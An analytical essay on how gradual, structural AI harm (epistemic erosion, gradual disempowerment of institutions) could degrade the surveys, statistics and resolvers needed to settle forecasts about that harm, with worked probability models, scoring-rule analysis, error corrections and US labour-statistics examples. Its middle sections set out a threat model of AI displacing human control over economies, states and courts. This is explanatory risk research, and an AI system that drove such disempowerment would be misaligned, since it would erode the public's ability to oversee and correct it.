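# When structural AI harm damages the data and judges needed to settle forecasts about it

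## How a forecasting question is settled, and how structural AI harm can reach the process

In a forecasting question, people estimate the probability of a future event, under written rules for deciding the answer later. Online platforms collect these probabilities and score them once the answer is known. Metaculus, for example, combines its users' estimates into a community prediction and keeps a track record for each forecaster. Prediction markets such as Polymarket get a similar number from the prices at which traders buy and sell shares in an outcome. Nonprofits and government agencies sponsor some questions because they want forecasts to inform decisions.

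Some forecasting questions are about slow damage from artificial intelligence, such as whether the public knows less than it did or whether courts and statistical offices still do their jobs. The damage can also affect the surveys, records and people needed later to establish whether it happened. Questions about elections or rocket launches mostly don't have this problem.

### From the event to the ruling

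Metaculus users forecast the four-week average of initial jobless claims for July 2021, and the question was settled at 395,000. An answer like that depends on a chain of six links. The first is the state of the world, in which people lost their jobs. The second is the traces this left, which were applications for unemployment benefit. Many people who lost jobs applied, but those who didn't left no trace of this kind. Officials then counted the applications, which is measurement, and the government released the count, which is publication. In the last two links, someone at the platform checks the published figure against the question's rules and then enters a ruling.

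A forecasting question's *resolution criteria* are the written rules for what counts as Yes or, in a numerical question, which number counts. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the text as closely as a reasonable reading allows, so that people who read the same words do not forecast different things. The *resolution source* is the dataset, publication or body that the criteria name as evidence. The *resolver* is whoever applies the criteria, which may be a person, a panel, a voting group or an AI system. On Metaculus, only administrators resolve public questions, though for the most important ones the platform can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide. The *resolution* is the official ruling.

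Platforms differ in how strictly a resolver must follow a source. Polymarket's *Understanding Resolution Criteria* separates markets that only a named source can settle from markets settled by a consensus of credible reporting. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* distinguishes questions about what a source will report from questions about the "true answer", for which the source is a stand-in. Metaculus assumes a question is about the true answer unless its author stresses otherwise.

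This choice determines how a damaged source affects a question. If the question is about what the source reports, the correct answer is the reported figure, even if it is corrupted. If the question is about the truth, the resolver may reject the figure, and Metaculus administrators will try to replace a source they judge defunct, obsolete or inadequate with a functional equivalent. But someone must first judge that the source has become unreliable, and the damage may not be apparent.

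Long-range questions about society depend especially heavily on their sources. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and prefers one about the country's score in the 2050 edition of Freedom in the World, a report that rates political freedom. The advice is sound, since nobody could agree on the day a country collapsed. But following it ties the forecast to one organisation's scoring methods for decades, and Metaculus notes that question writers often assume, without saying so, that a source's methodology will stay the same.

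When the chain visibly breaks, the resolver can cancel the question without an answer, leaving forecasts on it unscored. This is called *annulment*. Metaculus labels such a question "Ambiguous" when reality is unclear, for instance because reports conflict or an expected data source has disappeared, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question didn't properly provide for them.

### Harm without an event

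*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes risks that involve neither misuse nor malfunction. For example, on one reading of the First World War's origins, interlocking railway schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

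Structural harm here means damage that builds up across society or institutions without one datable event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control over AI as having no single agent behind it and no defining event. The lack of a date makes a forecasting question harder to settle. Metaculus warns that a question is biased towards No when showing that something happened takes a lot of research, and the evidence of slow damage is spread over many small changes.

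One kind of structural harm is damage to shared knowledge, meaning the records and checked claims a society relies on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this epistemic erosion. Many individually reasonable uses of AI, such as research institutions publishing faster with AI tools, together weaken how a society forms, verifies and spreads knowledge, even though no single use ruins anything. Some people then give up on telling true from false. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes an additional loop in which AI systems report the news, other AI systems take in and spread those reports, and the output may contaminate the primary sources that both people and machines rely on.

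Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, put the checking problem into symbols. Let V be the volume of new claims and C the capacity to check them. The "resilience gradient" is

R(t) = dC/dt − dV/dt,

the growth of checking capacity minus the growth of claims. If R stays below zero, Singh expects real checking to give way to acceptance of whatever sounds fluent and familiar. A second formula covers the strain on the people who check: F = L / (A × Q), where L is the load of recycled material, A the attention available and Q the ability to tell good claims from bad. If the load doubles while attention halves, strain rises fourfold. These are proposals, and Singh analysed no new data. A negative R also means only that claims are growing faster than checking capacity, which could go on for some time before a backlog appeared. Still, the model makes clear where this kind of harm enters the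 chain. It spoils the traces and overloads measurement, and where a market rests on credible reporting it also degrades what the resolver reads.

Dependence on AI for information and judgment can do damage even while the records stay sound, because people stop consulting them. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word *epistemia* for a condition in which a plausible answer takes the place of evaluating the claim. On this account, the harm can occur even when the answer is correct, so a survey that counted correct answers could miss it. This dependence can affect how a forecast is settled wherever measurement relies on asking people questions, and again when the resolver reads the evidence. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that if most people use agents with overlapping training data, the agents' behaviour may converge,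 in which case panel members who use different assistants may still not give independent opinions.

It is uncertain how far such dependence has gone, and using a chatbot every week does not amount to depending on it. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism reported that weekly use of generative AI across six markets rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Use for news is much lower. According to the University of Oxford, the institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets found that 10% used chatbots for news each week, up from 7%. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) noted that this use was not rising in the UK and US. The institute's survey also found trust in news at 37%, the lowest since the series began in 2015, but this is not evidence that AI caused the fall.

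*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for how AI could weaken institutions. It argues that economies and states broadly serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over that work, economies and states will no longer depend on people for it and will face much less pressure to respond to the public. The paper cites the example of states that live off oil revenue and have less reason to answer to their citizens.

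The result could look ordinary. Elections could continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law is. Oversight boards could remain in place but struggle to exercise real control. GDP could grow, masking the loss of human influence over what the economy produces. If the same thing happened to a statistical office or a court, it would damage the publication and ruling steps of settling a forecast. Reports would still appear on schedule under the same institution's name, but its staff would no longer understand what they signed.

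Kulveit and colleagues concede that detection is hard, partly because many of these systems have no external reference point to measure them against. They suggest indicators, including the AI share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but people would still have to collect that data. They also recommend investing in forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what would follow if some condition held, though these markets need trustworthy rulings like any other.

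These arguments concern a possible future, and they have critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms of two gradual scenarios, including one by Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the harsher claim that AI systems already in use erode expertise and short-circuit decision-making. Their thesis is also contested, and *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* presents it alongside a response by Andrew Perlman.

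### Two simpler problems

Vague wording also produces bad rulings, even when the evidence is intact. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat item for less than $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly, and an arbiter had to decide. More precise wording would have prevented most of the trouble.

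Gil's other case had clear wording and still went wrong. A contract on the Tradesports exchange concerned a North Korean missile launch and required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The launch took place, but officials declined to confirm the specifics, which they treated as a matter of national intelligence, and the contract settled as No. This case is closer to the problem of structural harm, because the required confirmation was never published and the ruling still followed the rules. However, the confirmation was missing because of official secrecy, which a careful question writer might have anticipated, and not because of the launch itself. With structural harm, the harm being forecast also distorts the evidence used to settle the question, so the source may be least reliable when the true answer is Yes.

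At the other extreme, human extinction would leave nobody to settle a forecast or collect on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from severe disruption, which is a weaker claim and one that survivors could investigate. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment might end in extinction. Before that, though, there could be a long period in which surveys still came out, platforms still ran and resolvers still gave rulings that looked no different from the one on jobless claims.

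### A question about public knowledge

In an invented example, forecasters are asked, "Between 2026 and 2032, will the share of adults in a country who correctly answer a fixed set of well-documented factual questions fall by ten percentage points, according to a named national survey?" The survey's 2026 figure is 60%. Its staff mark responses against an answer key, and a panel rules on disputes. In this example AI causes a loss of knowledge, though a correct Yes would establish only the loss and not its cause.

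The survey could miss the loss if the mix of people who respond changes. Suppose the true share has dropped to 48% by 2032, so the correct ruling is Yes. In 2026, half of the adults approached responded, whatever they knew. By 2032, some of those who have given up on sorting true from false have also lost patience with surveys, so 40% of the people who would answer wrongly take part, compared with 50% of those who would answer correctly. Out of every 100 adults approached, 24 informed people and about 21 uninformed people respond. The survey reports 54%, a fall of six points, and the ruling is No. Respondents who looked up the answers with an accurate chatbot would also hide the loss. An inaccurate chatbot could lower the figure instead, and the survey would then record a collapse in knowledge among people who would have done better unaided.

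The answer key is also vulnerable, though it seems safer because the facts are well documented and the set is fixed. Some facts change over six years, so someone in 2032 must use the reference works and expert opinion of the time to decide whether each answer from 2026 still holds. If a false answer has spread into those works, the key may change to match it, and the survey will count everyone who has absorbed the error as correct. Freezing the key in 2026 avoids this, but the survey then counts people who know that a fact has changed as wrong and exaggerates the decline.

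*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes the underlying circular problem for AI systems that screen misinformation. Their designers must trust the process that flagged a claim to know that the claim is false, but they must already know that it is false to trust the process. One way out would be to use only facts that nobody expects to revise. The paper discusses 30 examples from Peter Vickers, a defender of scientific consensus, such as the fact that the Sun is a star, and objects that such facts are few and mostly remote from politics. A survey of them would have a stable answer key but would reveal little about the subjects on which confusion is most likely to spread.

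If a forecaster complained in 2033 that participation had become lopsided, or that the key had shifted, the panel would have to decide whether the survey still measured what it measured in 2026. Its members would read the survey's methodology report, which staff may have drafted with AI, and outside literature that may contain the same errors as the key. If the members consulted AI assistants trained on overlapping data, they could agree quickly and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. This could happen even if every member were careful and honest. The survey would have come out on time and recorded a fall of less than ten points, and the documents would give the panel no strong reason to overrule that figure.

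## How harm to the evidence distorts the answer and the forecast

In the invented survey example, knowledge fell by twelve points but the panel wrongly ruled No. A forecaster who puts a probability on that question in 2026 also has to allow for other outcomes, including a correct ruling, a false Yes and a cancellation. A small probability model includes these outcomes. Its numbers are also invented, and they illustrate how the effects work without estimating them for any real survey.

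### A model with three rulings

The model sorts the possible worlds of 2032 by how far the true share of correct answers has fallen. "No harm" means a fall of less than ten percentage points, so the correct ruling is No. "Moderate harm" is a fall of ten to twenty points and "severe harm" a fall of twenty or more, and in both cases the correct ruling is Yes. The forecaster starts with a probability for each world, and each world has its own chances of a Yes ruling, a No ruling and an annulment.

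| World in 2032 | Prior probability | Yes | No | Annulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 50% | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Moderate harm | 30% | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Severe harm | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Under moderate harm, the survey and the panel mostly still work and usually detect the loss. Under severe harm, many of the people who lost the knowledge have stopped answering surveys, the answer key contains errors, and the panel often can't agree that the survey still measures anything. The chance that the question resolves Yes therefore rises with the harm at first and then falls.

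To get the overall chance of each ruling, multiply each world's prior by its chance of that ruling and add up:

- Yes: 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.295
- No: 0.50 × 0.93 + 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.620
- Annulled: 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.085

Forecasts on annulled questions are not scored, so a forecaster's score depends only on the questions that receive an answer. Among those, the chance of a Yes is 0.295 / (0.295 + 0.620), or about 32%, although the probability of harm is 50%.

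Annulment accounts for a small part of the gap. It removes harmful worlds more often than harmless ones, which lowers the probability of harm among settled questions to 46%. Wrong rulings account for the other fourteen points. Most of the gap depends on the bottom row of the table. If severe harm were easy to see, and the chances in that row were 90%, 5% and 5%, the best forecast would be 43%.

### Why the score rewards a forecast of the ruling

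Platforms commonly score forecasts with the Brier score, which Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes as the squared error of a probabilistic forecast. Code a Yes as 1 and a No as 0, subtract the forecast and square the result. Lower is better. (Some platforms add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the score and changes nothing else.)

The Brier score is a *strictly proper* scoring rule. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, define this as a rule under which people expect their best score only if they report what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes that a Yes has probability q and reports p, the expected score is

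q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared difference is zero only when p equals q. Here q is the probability of the answer that the resolver enters, so the true state of public knowledge affects the formula only through that answer.

With q at 32.2%, a forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.250 and a forecast of 32% has 0.218. The difference is hard to notice on one question, but over a hundred similar and independent questions, a forecaster who said 32% would usually score better than one who said 50%. If someone could score the same settled questions against the truth, the 50% forecast would do better, with 0.250 against 0.270.

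*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) treats this reversal as a general hazard when the data used to check forecasts contain errors. According to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), noise in such data generally favours more spread-out forecasts, and each level of noise needs its own adjustment to the scoring rule. In the survey example, the errors mostly turn a Yes into a No, so they favour low forecasts rather than spread-out ones. Liu and Chen propose an adjusted score with the same expected value as a score against the truth. With the example's error rates, this score would make 46% the best forecast on a settled question. But calculating it requires knowing those rates, which depend on the harm in the survey example.

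The 32% forecast is still honest, and it is a good estimate of how the panel will rule. The mistake occurs later, when a sponsor treats it as the probability that the public has lost knowledge.

Prediction markets have the same problem. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a price can be right about how a contract will settle but biased about the event itself, and that a casual observer cannot separate the two. Argentina's inflation-linked bonds are an older example, with no AI involved. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that the bonds quickly lost value after the government began manipulating the official inflation index in 2007. Shop prices were still rising fast, but the bonds paid out according to the published figure, so investors priced them on that figure.

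On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, and it becomes final unless someone else challenges it. If a challenge escalates, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that the market's result can differ from what happened, and gives the 2024 World Blitz chess championship as an example. Organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but only one outcome could count as true in the market.

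Disputes over ordinary markets are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those that UMA had settled. This low rate is mildly reassuring about markets on elections and sports results, but it is much weaker evidence about markets on slow harm. A dispute requires someone with grounds to object, and in the survey example the documents gave nobody strong grounds.

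### What a sponsor can't recover from a forecast

A sponsor can't simply scale the 32% back up, because different beliefs can produce the same forecast. A forecaster who is certain of moderate harm should report 74%, because 70 of the 95 questions settled in that world are ruled Yes. One who is certain of severe harm should report only 43% (30 of 70). But 43% is also the right report for a forecaster who puts moderate harm at 56% and no harm at 44%, so the sponsor can't tell from the number which of these two beliefs the forecaster holds.

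The forecast can also fall while the outlook worsens. If the probability of harm stays at 50% but 20 percentage points move from moderate to severe, the priors become 50% for no harm, 10% for moderate harm and 40% for severe harm. The chance of a Yes drops to 21.5%, the chance of annulment rises to 13.5%, and the best forecast falls from 32% to 25%. Anyone following the forecast on a platform would probably think the outlook had improved.

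### What each ruling is worth as evidence

After 2032, a reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each world given the ruling, by dividing that world's contribution to the ruling's probability by the ruling's total probability. If the ruling is Yes, the probability of severe harm is 0.060 / 0.295, or about 20%.

| World | Before the ruling | After a Yes | After a No | After annulment |
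|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 50% | 8% | 75% | 12% |
| Moderate harm | 30% | 71% | 12% | 18% |
| Severe harm | 20% | 20% | 13% | 71% |

A Yes is strong evidence of some harm, but it barely changes the probability of severe harm, because a Yes is about as likely under severe harm (30%) as it is overall (29.5%). After a No, there is still a 25% probability of harm, and slightly more than half of that is for severe harm.

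Annulment is the most alarming of the three outcomes because it raises the probability of severe harm from 20% to 71%. Yet platforms treat it as the absence of a result. That is fair to forecasters, who shouldn't lose points because a source broke, but it distorts any study of the harm itself. Suppose a sponsor reviews 1,000 questions like this one to learn how often AI damages public knowledge. The 85 annulled questions include 60 of the 200 cases of severe harm and only 10 of the 500 harmless cases. A review of only the settled questions would miss 30% of the severe cases, even if every ruling were correct.

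Epidemiologists face a similar problem when people refuse a test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a survey in which 19 of 244 pregnant participants declined a rapid HIV test. Those who declined differed from the others in age, education and other respects. The researchers gave more weight to tested participants who resembled those who had refused, which changed their estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point. This method needs recorded traits that explain who is missing. For an annulled question, the most important trait is the severity of the harm, which nobody could establish.

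Annulment can also distort forecasts upwards. Metaculus warns about questions that have no clear way to resolve No, and so can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled. Every scored question of this kind will have resolved Yes, so the best forecast is close to 100%, however likely the forecaster thinks the event is.

### Correcting the rate over many questions

A single ruling leaves a good deal of doubt, but a sponsor with many similar questions might hope to correct the overall rate of harm. Medicine has a standard tool for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Positive results come partly from true cases that the test detects and partly from false alarms:

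observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the HIV survey, 12 of the 225 people tested were positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study against a laboratory test, the rapid test had a detection rate of 94.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, which implies that more than half of the positives were false. The standard error of the corrected estimate was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the false-alarm rate came from only 32 uninfected people.

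For the survey questions, the rates have to come from settled questions only. Out of 1,000 questions the resolver settles 915, and 295 of those are Yes, an observed rate of 32.2%. The false-alarm rate is 25 out of 490 harmless cases, or 5.1%. Suppose the sponsor assumes a detection rate of 90%, perhaps because the survey performed that well in earlier decades. The correction gives

(0.322 − 0.051) / (0.90 − 0.051) = 0.32.

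So it changes almost nothing, because the false alarms it takes out and the missed cases it puts back nearly cancel. The actual detection rate is 270 out of 425 harmful cases, or about 64%, and with that figure the answer is

(0.322 − 0.051) / (0.635 − 0.051) = 0.46.

This is the true rate of harm among settled questions. It is still short of 50%, since the formula never sees the annulled ones.

The 64% is hard to know. It is an average of 74% under moderate harm and 43% under severe harm, and it changes with the mix of the two. In the worse outlook described earlier, with severe harm at 40% and moderate harm at 10%, the observed rate falls to 25%. A sponsor who had learned the correct 64% from an earlier batch and applied it here would estimate 34% and conclude that harm had become less common since the earlier 46%. In fact, severe harm has doubled, half of all the questions still involve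 harm, and the true rate among settled questions is 43%.

Antibody surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic had this problem without any AI involvement. *Serology Assays Used in SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence Surveys Worldwide* cautions that a test's detection rate is not fixed, and recommends reporting it separately by severity of disease and time since infection. Antibodies fade, so people who had the virus can later test negative. *How to detect and reduce potential sources of biases* points out that several studies found a declining share of people with antibodies, although the share who have ever caught the virus can't decline in a closed population. The error was detectable because the result was impossible. Public ignorance can fall, so a measured fall would not alert the sponsor to a similar error. *From case counts to probability sampling* uses the formula and notes that, with large samples,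 it is unbiased "under constant test characteristics".

Researchers have recently begun to use the correction with AI systems that mark other systems' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with the error rates estimated from a set of answers that people have also marked. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one system and reuse them for another. On a set of biology questions, the first of two systems was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but the raw marks from two AI judges put it about 12 or 13 points behind. After correction with reused error rates, it appeared 22 points behind under one judge and 33 under the other, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference. Both judges were much worse at marking the first system's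 answers, so the reused rates didn't fit it.

Fiedler suggests checking whether the judge's quality differs between the systems before using the same rates for both. It would have caught the biology failure. In mathematics, the check found no clear difference, yet the shared correction still produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between two nearly equal systems. Using separate rates removed the false confidence in biology, but the intervals then ran from roughly −64 to +53 points under one judge, which is too wide to be useful.

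Those intervals are wide because the formula divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so a small gap magnifies any error in the observed rate. If the two rates are 85 points apart, a three-point error in the observed rate shifts the answer by about 3.5 points. If they are 10 points apart, the same error shifts it by 30 points. If the rates are equal, a Yes is just as likely without harm as with it, so the observed rate is the same whatever the true rate, and no formula can recover the true rate from it.

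*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists better-than-guessing performance as an assumption. But Edwards and colleagues note that the formula also works for a test that is worse than chance, provided its error rates are known. Someone who knows that a source reliably reports the opposite of the truth can still learn from it.

A sponsor who doesn't know the detection rate can at least use a range. *From Alarms to Probabilities* uses ranges to correct for errors by people who review recordings of industrial machinery for faults. These reviewers raised false alarms 57.9% of the time on the hardest cases, so the correction uses false-alarm rates of 5% to 10% for easy groups of recordings and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard ones. In the survey example, detection rates from 45% to 90% give true rates from 68% down to 32%. The observed rate also rules out some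 values. If 32% of rulings are Yes, a detection rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would imply that harm had occurred in 136% of cases.

The bigger obstacle is obtaining such rates. The HIV researchers had a laboratory test to compare with. A similar comparison for public knowledge in 2032 would need a second, undamaged way of establishing the truth, and a sponsor who had one would use it to settle the questions.

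### When alarm produces a false Yes

The errors described so far mostly hide harm, but damaged evidence can also show harm that hasn't happened. In the survey example, suppose the true share of correct answers is still 60% in 2032, but well-informed people have become suspicious of surveys. Only a third of them now take part, compared with half of everyone else. Out of every 100 adults approached, 20 informed and 20 uninformed people respond. The survey result is therefore 50%, a fall of ten points, and the panel rules Yes although nobody has lost any knowledge. Panel members who have read years of warnings about AI may also be inclined to rule Yes in a doubtful case.

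Some evidence links distrust to more pessimistic views of the world. Cavallo and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of US respondents didn't trust official inflation statistics, and those respondents expected inflation 50% higher, on average, than people who trusted them. The comparison doesn't show which caused the other. In an experiment in Argentina, the same researchers found that people reacted nearly twice as strongly to news of higher inflation as to news of lower inflation, even when the news came from unofficial sources. These findings concern household expectations, not rulings on forecasts, but they are a reason for caution about any question settled by what people say they perceive.

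Changing the model's no-harm row to 35% Yes, 60% No and 5% annulled raises the best forecast to 49%, almost exactly the true probability of harm, because false alarms and missed cases offset each other in the average. Both kinds of error still make individual rulings wrong, so the rulings become much less reliable. A Yes now means a 61% probability of harm, down from 92%, and a No means 34%, up from 25%. A sponsor who compared only the forecast with the true probability would think the question was working well.

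False alarms matter most when harm is rare, as in the HIV survey. If harm had occurred in only 5% of settled questions, about six in ten Yes rulings would be false at the original model's error rates. Whether the rulings overstate or understate harm overall therefore depends partly on how common it is. Someone who thinks AI has done little damage to public knowledge has more reason to worry about false alarms than about missed cases.

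### Whether early harm is still measurable

A sensible objection to the model is that forecasters should ask about mild damage instead of waiting for severe harm, because mild damage comes first, while the surveys and panels still work. The model partly supports this. If we remove the severe world and rescale the other probabilities, moderate harm has a probability of 37.5% and the best forecast is 30%. The gap between them is about seven points, down from eighteen, and a Yes still means about a 90% probability of harm.

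Singh's *Epistemic Destabilization* describes how such early measurement might work. One proposed warning sign is that claims outpace the capacity to check them for several periods in a row, for instance three or four quarters. Others are shrinking variety in what people write and reviewers falling back on surface features such as length or number of citations. Researchers would set their thresholds in advance and compare the results with archives that AI text is unlikely to have reached, such as print-only collections.

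This would be worth doing, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Singh allows that reviewers may adapt to AI tools and seem less tired while their judgment gets worse. One of the warning signs would then improve as the harm grew. A question also needs a threshold. If mild harm means a three-point fall, a question that requires a ten-point fall will correctly settle as No and give no warning. A lower threshold would catch the fall but also pick up more of the survey's ordinary noise.

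Asking every year would help catch harm while it is still growing, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each yearly question had a 5% chance of a false Yes and the errors were independent, six questions would have a 26% chance of producing at least one. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because every question would use the same survey and much the same panel.

So the objection holds where the harm builds slowly enough to stay in the measurable range for years, and where someone measured a baseline before it began. Neither condition is guaranteed for a question opened in 2026 with a single deadline in 2032. Whoever writes the question can't know in 2026 which row of the table will apply when the panel meets.

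### Whether readers can discount a known bias

The other objection is that if everyone knows a source leans one way, people can allow for it. The best evidence that they do comes from Argentina. In December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues gave survey respondents an inflation figure of 10%, 20% or 30% and attributed it to either an official or an unofficial source. Official figures at the time ran about ten percentage points below unofficial ones. Respondents reacted to an official 10% much as they did to an unofficial 20%, and to an official 20% much as they did to an unofficial 30%, which suggests they corrected the official figure by about the right amount.

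Conditions in Argentina were unusually good for this. The bias was roughly constant, and rival indices showed how large it was. Statisticians at the agency had spoken publicly about the interference. With inflation at 15% to 30% a year, households had a strong reason to follow it closely, since they needed an estimate to agree on rents and wages.

In the original example, the invented survey reported that 54% of adults were informed when the true share was 48%. Suppose the harm goes further, so that the true share falls to 40% and participation among uninformed adults drops from 40% to 28%. Out of every 100 adults approached, 20 informed and about 17 uninformed people respond, and the survey again reports 54%. A reader who had learned to subtract six points would be right in the first case and eight points too optimistic in the second. Knowing that the survey overstates this share wouldn't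 help the reader tell the two cases apart; they would need a separate measure of who had stopped answering.

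## Official statistics that shrink or go missing

Statistical agencies publish a survey's response rate, the share of its sample that takes part, which gives a rough measure of how many people have stopped answering. In the invented survey, the rate would have dropped from 50% to about 45% in the milder case and 37% in the worse one, so a reader could have told the two apart. It would not have shown which adults had dropped out.

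An official series can stop, continue with a smaller or less representative sample, or change its method. *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics* (Johnson, 2026) recounts how Britain's labour force survey did all three within a few years. Its response rate fell below 20% in 2022. The Office for National Statistics then suspended normal publication from October 2023 to January 2024 and published experimental figures that drew on administrative records. AI caused neither these problems nor the similar ones at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), whose figures settle many forecasting questions.

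### Fewer answers to the same survey

BLS builds its monthly jobs report from two surveys. The Census Bureau surveys households to measure the unemployment rate, and BLS asks employers how many people are on their payrolls. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Statistics* (2026) that between 2015 and 2025 the response rate fell from 87% to 69% for the household survey and from 62% to 42% for the employer survey. The household rate was 64% in November 2025, which Johnson says is the lowest on record.

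When fewer people answer a survey, its margin of error widens. BLS used to require enough precision that a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate would be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance. In April 2025 it relaxed the requirement to 0.3 points because it expected response rates to make the old one hard to meet.

This matters most for questions where the true figure is near the threshold. Suppose a question asks whether unemployment rose by at least 0.2 points in a month. Assume that BLS tests for significance at the 90% confidence level, that errors follow a normal curve and that the survey only just meets each requirement. If unemployment hasn't changed, the chance that the survey shows a rise of 0.2 points or more goes from 5% under the old requirement to about 14% under the new one. If the true rise is 0.1 points, the chance goes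 from 21% to 29%. A true rise slightly above 0.2 points would also be wrongly ruled No more often, while a true rise of a full point would still get a Yes almost every time.

Forecasters can allow for random error, because BLS publishes margins of error for its main figures. Those margins don't cover *nonresponse bias*, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Before any adjustment, the error is

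(1 − response rate) × (average among respondents − average among non-respondents).

Suppose unemployment is 4% among people who answer a survey and 5% among people who don't. The survey reports 4% whatever the response rate, but the true figure is 4.13% at a response rate of 87% and 4.31% at 69%. The survey would miss this rise of nearly 0.2 points, even with a larger sample at the same response rate. This error pushes every ruling in the same direction, whereas random error produces wrong rulings in both directions.

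GAO cites studies by Census and BLS staff that found little bias in the household survey's unemployment rate, both in 2017–2019 and when response collapsed at the start of the pandemic. The studies don't cover the years since 2021. The agencies reweight the answers to make up for missing groups, as the HIV researchers did, with the same limitation. BLS has not released its assessments of the employer survey, partly because it has trouble linking the survey to more complete records. It told GAO in July 2026 that it expected to publish a new study by the end of the year.

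A shrinking sample can also end a series. BLS won't publish an estimate that falls below its quality and confidentiality standards, and between fiscal years 2020 and 2025 it cut its target for monthly employer-survey estimates from 25,450 to 22,900. For example, it no longer reports employment in breakfast cereal manufacturing. Falling manufacturing employment also contributed. Detailed figures disappear first, so a question about jobs in one narrow industry is more likely to lose its data than a question about national unemployment.

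A forecaster might monitor all this with a *companion question*, a question about whether another question's source is still sound. A companion question tied to BLS's own accuracy goals could keep resolving Yes as the data got worse. BLS met the accuracy goal for its household survey in every month from fiscal year 2020 to 2025 while precision slipped, then relaxed the goal for 2026. During the pandemic, it had also temporarily lowered its target for monthly revisions to the employer survey. Using a fixed number instead, such as a household response rate of at least 65%, would avoid this problem.

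### New figures and new methods

BLS revises its employer figures as late replies come in, and again when it compares them with unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs. GAO traces the estimates of job growth in July 2023:

| Published | Jobs added in July 2023 | At least 180,000? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 187,000 | Yes |
| September 2023 | 157,000 | No |
| October 2023 | 236,000 | Yes |
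| February 2024 | 184,000 | Yes |
| February 2025 | 148,000 | No |

These revisions are not a sign of damage. Manning and Mance, who both work at BLS, explain in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that the agency usually has only 9 to 16 days to gather replies before it starts on the first estimate, and they regard the later refinement as a strength. Question writers only need to say which release counts. According to a copy on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, a Polymarket contract on September 2025 unemployment ruled out all revisions after the first release, which gives a quick and unambiguous answer but relies on the least complete data.

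A new survey method causes more trouble, because it can change the figure even when what it measures has not changed. BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer online from 2027. If people report more unemployment online than to an interviewer, enough to raise the rate by 0.2 percentage points, any question about whether the rate rises between a month before the switch and a month after it would start 0.2 points closer to a Yes. The agencies could measure the difference by running both versions side by side, but that costs money, and their officials told GAO that funding constraints may already delay the online option.

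### The month that BLS couldn't measure

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The household survey asks what people were doing in the week that includes the 12th of the month, and interviewers normally call the week after. In October, both weeks fell within the shutdown. BLS suspended data collection and did not collect the October data later, so there is no official unemployment rate for October 2025.

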